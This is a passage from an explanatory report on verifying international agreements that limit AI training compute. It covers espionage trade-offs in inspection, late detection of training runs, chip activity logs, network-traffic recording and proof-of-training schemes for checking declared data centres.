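A country would also have difficulty proving that it has not cheated. Opening its declared data centres cannot show that it has no secret ones, while a single secret data centre is enough to show that it has cheated. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims.

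### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

To trust each other to comply with an arms-control agreement, countries need to see inside each other's facilities, but what they see could also help them in a later war. The arms-control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is a main reason such agreements are rare.

This problem is worse for some technologies than for others. In other work that Daley cites, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have one purpose, so satellites can count them without revealing many other secrets. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which one it makes may also learn a company's commercial methods.

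AI data centres are large and fixed in place, like missile silos, but the same chips can serve customers, train commercial models and run military programmes. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how much computing power the country could mobilise in a crisis, and where its weak points are.

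Daley thinks these difficulties make one another worse. A country that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can recognise a forbidden training run in a set of records can probably also find other information in them. A country also has to consider what its rival might learn from the same records in ten years.

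Daley mainly proposes that monitoring systems separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and let the inspected country check what information leaves the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole agreement against a major power's intelligence service.

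### When detection comes too late

Even reliable detection may be of little use if it comes after the developer has finished training. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only then provides "information, not a warning". A model is a set of files, and a country that has copied them to several places can't easily prove that it has deleted them all.

Unilateral methods give the most warning when the violation involves new construction. Colossus 2 took a year to grow about fivefold, and Epoch tracked the growth in satellite images. A rival government that spotted a comparable undeclared site early would have months to ask questions.

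Monitors may have almost no time to catch an undeclared run at a known site. A cluster the size of Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day, probably before inspectors could arrive. Evidence from customs and banks tends to come even later. The US indictments behind Epoch's smuggling estimate, for example, describe shipments that had already taken place. To give useful warning about known sites, monitors would need a continuous record of what the chips were doing, which requires the other country's cooperation.

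Daley also wants both sides to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. These could escalate from extra inspections to suspending access to each other's markets. Without such a plan, a government that detected a violation might spend the remaining time deciding how to respond.

The threshold would also go out of date, as the EU's could, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less training compute. A country could then obey the agreement and still train the kind of model the threshold was meant to reveal. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) use compute thresholds only as a stand-in. They think an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development based on an argument that a given model is safe, but that AI safety is not yet understood well enough to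 design such an agreement.

### What cooperation would add

On-site inspections are the obvious next step after satellite images, and arms control offers several models. New START, the last US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, allowed 18 inspections a year. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons can carry out "challenge inspections" at short notice when one country suspects another of violating it. The IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear material so inspectors can see whether anyone has moved it between visits.

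Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a declared list, but this would not tell them what the chips had been doing last month. Wasil and colleagues think finding that out would probably require the chips to keep activity logs that their owners could not falsify. Chips could also report their location or send an alert when someone used them in a forbidden way. Countries and manufacturers would have to agree on the design, and millions of chips already in use lack these features.

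Devices outside the chips could avoid part of this problem. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the data that passes through a cluster's network. The operator would commit to the records when they are made, and inspectors would later examine a random sample on computers with no outside connection. According to the proposal, inspectors could use the records to tell training from answering users, which they can't do with satellites or electricity meters.

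With the developer's cooperation, inspectors could also check the data and procedure used in training. In a proof of training data, a developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, along with the code and the data used between them. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file so that they can detect any later changes. The inspectors then choose some stretches of training at random, repeat them, and check that they arrive at nearly the same model. If a developer had falsified 50 stretches out of 1,000, inspectors who repeated 50, or 5 percent of the training, would have a better than 90 percent chance of choosing at least one false stretch.

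This could settle questions that outside tests leave open, such as whether the declared run's data included a particular book. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists the use of agreed training code and data among the claims that such tools could check. Amodo is developing such tools, so it has a stake in the idea.

Developers might not have to show their data to a rival. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct. According to the Oxford report, a workable scheme could combine special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both countries have verified, where they could run such checks.

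The most recent assessment is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which a group of Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It sets out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers judge that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

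All of these systems check the sites and chips that a country has declared. A perfect proof of how a developer trained one model would not show that it had trained no others, and monitoring devices would not cover data centres that lacked them. Satellites, customs data and informants would therefore still be needed, mainly to look for chips outside the system. A complete scheme would probably combine several methods, using satellite images to choose where to inspect, much as the IAEA does now.

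Opinions differ on how hard it would be to build such a scheme. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concludes that the difficulties would be worse than those of nuclear treaties without preparation, but that preparation could reduce the foreseeable ones to a level nuclear arms control has successfully managed. This preparation would include secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a first, incomplete verification system that countries could quickly extend when they had the political will.

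An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing verification methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI, and suggests short rounds of joint testing that could begin unofficially, before either government commits to a treaty.
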